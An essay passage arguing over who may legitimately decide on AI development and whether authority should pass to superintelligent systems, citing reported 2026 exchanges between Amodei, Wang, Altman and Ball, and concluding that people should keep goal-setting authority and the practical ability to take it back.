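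No single government can speak for everyone at risk, either. Congress could legitimately stop American companies, but if it let them go ahead, it would do so on behalf of American voters only, and Americans are about one in 25 people worldwide. OpenAI has said it will argue for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. A treaty between governments would be an imperfect substitute for the consent of the people they govern, some of whom cannot vote, but it would come closer to it than a decision by a company or a single country.

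### Giving AI the power to decide

If superior knowledge conferred authority, a superintelligence would eventually have the best claim to it. This became a public dispute in November 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees had come to think that humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once that was safe. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that it makes sense for people to drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

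Mills also collected earlier remarks by Amodei. In February, Amodei said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In a 2024 essay, he imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources, perhaps according to values derived from people's own. He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Rival executives objected without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball of OpenAI said the opposite view was extraordinarily common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcomed it.

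Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will (Castro 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He wanted AI to remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. In a second article by Mills (2026), *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, he distinguished letting AI govern, which he opposes, from letting it carry out tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". He has a point, since all of these companies sell AI agents that act with less and less supervision, but the criticism applies to Anthropic too.

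His distinction fits Estlund's argument. A self-driving car may drive better than its passenger, but the passenger still chooses the destination and a legislature still sets the traffic rules, so the car has a task but no authority. The comparison with cars therefore supports giving AI a great deal of work, but it doesn't support letting AI choose the goals.

Some tasks include choosing goals. Suppose a hospital lets an AI decide which patients receive donated kidneys. If doctors and the public have decided how to weigh a patient's age against time spent waiting, the AI is applying their rule. If the AI sets the weights itself, it is deciding whose life matters more, and a record of excellent medical predictions doesn't entitle it to do that. Distributing an economy's resources raises the same problem on a much larger scale.

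People also keep authority over a task only while they can take it back. They need to notice when the AI is doing something they would reject, and to have someone who can still do the work without it. A hospital that dismissed its transplant specialists might keep the legal right to switch off the AI but be unable to exercise that right. Voters could reasonably authorise such a system for five years, with human staff kept in training and a fresh vote at the end. If they handed over power permanently, they would also be deciding for children too young to vote, who could not reverse the decision as adults.
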